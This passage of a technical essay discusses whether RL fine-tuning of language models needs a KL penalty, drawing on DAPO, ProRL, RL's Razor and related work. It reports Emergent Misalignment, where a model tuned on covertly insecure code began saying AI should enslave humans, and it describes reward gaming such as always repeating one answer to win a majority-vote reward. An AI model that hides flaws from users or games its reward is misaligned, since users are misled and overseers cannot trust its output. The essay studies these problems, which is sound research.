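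Length is harder to judge. A padded reply to a simple question is a clear case of drift, but a reasoning model may need a longer response to solve a harder problem. *DAPO* allows for this by deducting nothing from responses of up to 16,384 tokens. The deduction then rises steadily to 1 point at 20,480 tokens. Before the deduction, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores -1, so an 18,432-token response with the right answer earns 0.5. The deduction discourages very long responses but doesn't identify which parts of them are unnecessary.

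The best-known evidence that fine-tuning can change a model's character comes from Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The tuned model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. When the researchers changed the training prompts so that users asked for insecure code for a security class, the resulting model did not change in this way.

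One plausible reading is that training on insecure code made the model more likely to write as a malicious or careless author would, and that it had already learned in pretraining what else such an author would say. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning with no KL penalty, so it doesn't test whether a penalty would have prevented the change. But the divergence need not be large. If the original model would give a misaligned answer once in 100,000 replies, raising that rate to 20% requires only 1.8 nats. In the 2019 experiments, the reversed sign produced a similar change even though the penalty was apparently working.

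### The case for dropping the penalty

The usual argument for a KL penalty is that a reward model becomes unreliable far from its training data. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one doesn't have this weakness. A policy can still reach the right answer through bad reasoning, but it can't raise its score by finding a style that the program overrates. *DAPO* uses such a program, which gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

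The paper gives another reason for dropping the penalty. A model that learns to produce long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point, so it doesn't need a restriction designed to keep an assistant close to its original behaviour. This means the penalty would work against the change developers want, but the experiments don't show whether it would also prevent some harm along the way. The table shows the scores of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024 as the researchers added each part of the recipe.

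| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30 |
| Plus ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Plus the higher clipping limit | 38 |
| Plus the deduction for length | 41 |
| Plus equal weight for every token | 42 |
| Plus skipping prompts where every sample was right or every sample was wrong | 50 |

DeepSeek's earlier training of the same base model had reached 47 in twice as many steps. No row isolates the KL penalty, so the results show that reinforcement learning can work well without it, but not whether removing it contributed to the 20-point gain. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long responses, follows DAPO in leaving the penalty out.

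Rewards computed without human judgment don't all provide the same protection. Some methods have no answer key and reward the majority answer among the policy's own samples, so a policy can earn the maximum reward by always giving the same answer, right or wrong. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) addresses this by excluding the answer itself from both the reward's updates and the KL penalty, so the policy can become more consistent only by changing its reasoning. It proves that replacing real reasoning with a fixed pattern produces a KL divergence that grows in proportion to the response's length. If half the tokens in a 1,000-token response each add at least 0.05 nats, the total is at least 25 nats. The proof assumes that the pattern changes a constant share of the tokens, and a very short pattern would produce a much smaller total.

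The most practical objection to the penalty is its memory use. The reference policy is usually a second model of the same size, and a 32-billion-parameter copy takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Zhang's penalty avoids the second model by using probabilities recorded when the policy generated each sample, but it doesn't hold the model near its starting point.

### Resetting the reference policy

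A fixed penalty can also stop useful training. If a 10,000-token response differs from the reference policy by an average of 0.01 nats per token, the total is 100 nats. At β = 0.01, the penalty is 1, which cancels the reward for a correct answer if correct answers score 1 and incorrect ones score 0. A better solution that required more divergence would have a penalty larger than its reward.

*ProRL* keeps the penalty but changes the policy it is measured against. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover later work, says that standard training on verifiable rewards stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence from the reference policy comes to dominate the objective. ProRL periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the tuned one and restarts the optimiser, clearing the information it stored from past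 updates. Each reset drops the penalty to zero, so the policy can change again.

In theory, repeatedly resetting the reference policy allows the same total change as a smaller β, so any further benefit must come from spreading the change out. A sudden collapse would still produce a large penalty, but gradual change would not, whether it made the model better or worse, because each new reference policy would include the earlier changes.

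### An online refiner

Ma and colleagues replace the KL penalty with corrections. They show the starting model the question, the policy's response and its reward, and ask it to correct the response with as few changes as possible. If the corrected version gets a higher reward, training encourages the policy to produce it. The starting model returns a sound response unchanged, which places almost no constraint on the policy, however far it has moved from the starting model. In one example, the starting model fixed an indexing error in a program, which raised the program's reward from −0.3 to 1.

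In the experiments with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the run with corrections kept improving while its KL divergence rose, and the run with a fixed penalty levelled off. The researchers then compared their method with DAPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for programming. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

| Test set | Before training | DAPO | With the refiner |
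|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 12.8 | 18.0 | 20.7 |
| HumanEval+ | 11.6 | 15.9 | 19.9 |
| MBPP | 36.2 | 39.4 | 44.4 |
| MBPP+ | 40.2 | 43.9 | 46.8 |
| Average | 25.2 | 29.3 | 33.0 |

The method beats DAPO by about 13%, not by 30.8% as the paper says, which is its gain over the untrained model. It also takes 48% more training time than DAPO (26.3 hours compared with 17.8). The comparison may also favour the refiner, because the settings listed for the DAPO run include a KL coefficient of 0.01, although the original DAPO recipe has no KL term. If the run used that coefficient, the experiment can't separate the benefit of the corrections from that of a weaker penalty.

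The refiner doesn't save memory either, since the starting model must remain available and also generate a response. The method accepts a correction if it raises the reward. That works well for programs with good tests, but a learned reward could increase even when a correction makes the text worse.

### Staying close without a penalty

A model trained with reinforcement learning may stay near its starting point even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They used GRPO, rewarded only success and set the KL coefficient to zero. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on example responses to the same prompts. After dozens of runs with different settings, they tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge,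 truthfulness and programming.

Reinforcement learning improved scores on the new task and left the other scores almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing some of the old abilities, most sharply in mathematics. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted how much of its earlier ability a model lost. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in that loss among the language models. In a smaller experiment on images, it explained 96%, while the size of the change in the network's weights explained at most 58%. The 71% and 96% figures use KL(π_ref ‖ π), the reverse of the usual penalty, but the usual direction still explained 93% in the image experiment.

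The image experiment shows why the two kinds of training differ. A small network had to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. Its earlier training had used all five equally often. Supervised fine-tuning that labels every even digit 0 moves the network ln 5, or 1.6 nats, from a uniform spread over the five labels without making it more accurate. Reinforcement learning rewards every even label equally, so it doesn't favor 0. When the researchers instead chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing answers, supervised fine-tuning forgot less than reinforcement learning did.

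The distribution that training moves towards is therefore what matters, and a policy's own samples are normally a nearby one. On the chemistry questions, imitating the model's own correct samples worked about as well as GRPO. SimPO, a relative of direct preference optimization with no reference policy, was trained on responses from other models. It behaved much like supervised fine-tuning, even though it also used incorrect examples.

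Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, for rewards of 0 or 1, policy gradients converge to the closest always-successful policy the model can represent. The proof requires that each update fit the successful samples almost perfectly and that the set of possible policies have a convenient mathematical form, which they acknowledge neural networks generally lack.

Staying close in KL divergence also doesn't preserve variety. Suppose a reference policy gives a wrong answer 90% of the time, correct solution A 9% of the time and correct solution B 1% of the time. The table compares the closest policy that succeeds 99% of the time with the policy reached by taking very small, exact policy gradient steps. As in the earlier toy policy, training adjusts one number per response.

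| | Solution A | Solution B | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest policy with 99% success | 89.1% | 9.9% | 2.22 |
| Policy gradients, stopped at 99% success | 98.6% | 0.4% | 2.31 |

The two policies are almost equally far from the starting policy, but policy gradients have nearly eliminated solution B because they strengthen common responses faster than rare ones. A model could therefore keep its scores on other benchmarks, as Shenfeld and colleagues found, and still lose most of its ways of solving a problem.

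Their result is also limited to verifiable rewards and to skills that benchmarks measure, so it leaves open whether a model trained on a learned reward without a penalty would keep its manner or character. Training a policy on its own samples does not guarantee stability either. The unpenalised runs by Ma and colleagues did this with a model of about the same size, and collapsed.

### What the objective leaves open without a penalty

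Matrenok and colleagues give a more basic reason for the KL penalty, which is that the optimal policy is degenerate without it. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal. One might explain its working clearly, another might mix three languages, and a third might write gibberish before the answer, but all three get the same score. With a penalty, there is a single optimal policy, and it puts more probability on text that is likely under the reference policy.

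Which of these policies training produces then depends on details such as the starting model, the learning rate, the clipping limits and when training stops. Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that these details often lead to a good outcome. But a developer who drops the penalty relies on them without stating what they should achieve, and changing one could alter behaviour that the reward doesn't measure.

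Dropping the penalty is riskier with a learned reward, because without it the optimal policy gives only the highest-scoring response, even if that score is a mistake. The case for dropping it is therefore much stronger for verifiable rewards than for human preferences. Matrenok and colleagues cite work in which well-designed KL penalties improved both reasoning and stability, so the question isn't settled for verifiable rewards either.

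### What developers do

Published practice varies more for verifiable rewards than for learned ones. Ma and colleagues report that the reasoning models Kimi K1.5 and DeepSeek-R1 were still trained with a KL penalty in 2025, but that researchers have gradually removed it since DAPO. The table covers published work from 2025 and 2026.

| Work | Reward | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K1.5 | Mainly verifiable, for reasoning | Kept |
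| *DAPO* | Verifiable | Dropped |
| *UloRL* | Verifiable | Dropped |
| *ProRL* | Verifiable | Kept, with a reference policy that resets |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Verifiable | Dropped for the language models |
| Matrenok and colleagues | Verifiable | Kept, with a strength that varies by prompt |
| Ma and colleagues, comparison runs for programming | Verifiable | Kept at 0.0001 |
| Ma and colleagues, comparison runs for general prompts | Learned | Kept at 0.01 |

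The last two rows come from the same team, which tuned the coefficient for each task and chose a value a hundred times larger for the learned reward. This fits the view that learned rewards need a stronger penalty, although the two rewards probably had different scales.

Developers can't remove the penalty from direct preference optimization by setting its coefficient, β, to zero. β multiplies the log ratios in the loss, so at zero the loss would be the same for every policy and the model would learn nothing. To train without a reference policy, developers have to change the loss, as SimPO does.

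These examples come mostly from research groups that publish their methods, so they may not represent the largest commercial models. In March 2025, the DAPO researchers complained that OpenAI's post on o1 and DeepSeek's report on R1 left out key training details, and that other groups were struggling to reproduce the results. A developer can name its algorithm without disclosing the KL coefficient, whether it resets the reference policy, or whether it uses the same settings for learned and verifiable rewards. Without those details, outsiders can't tell how strongly the penalty limited a finished model's drift.
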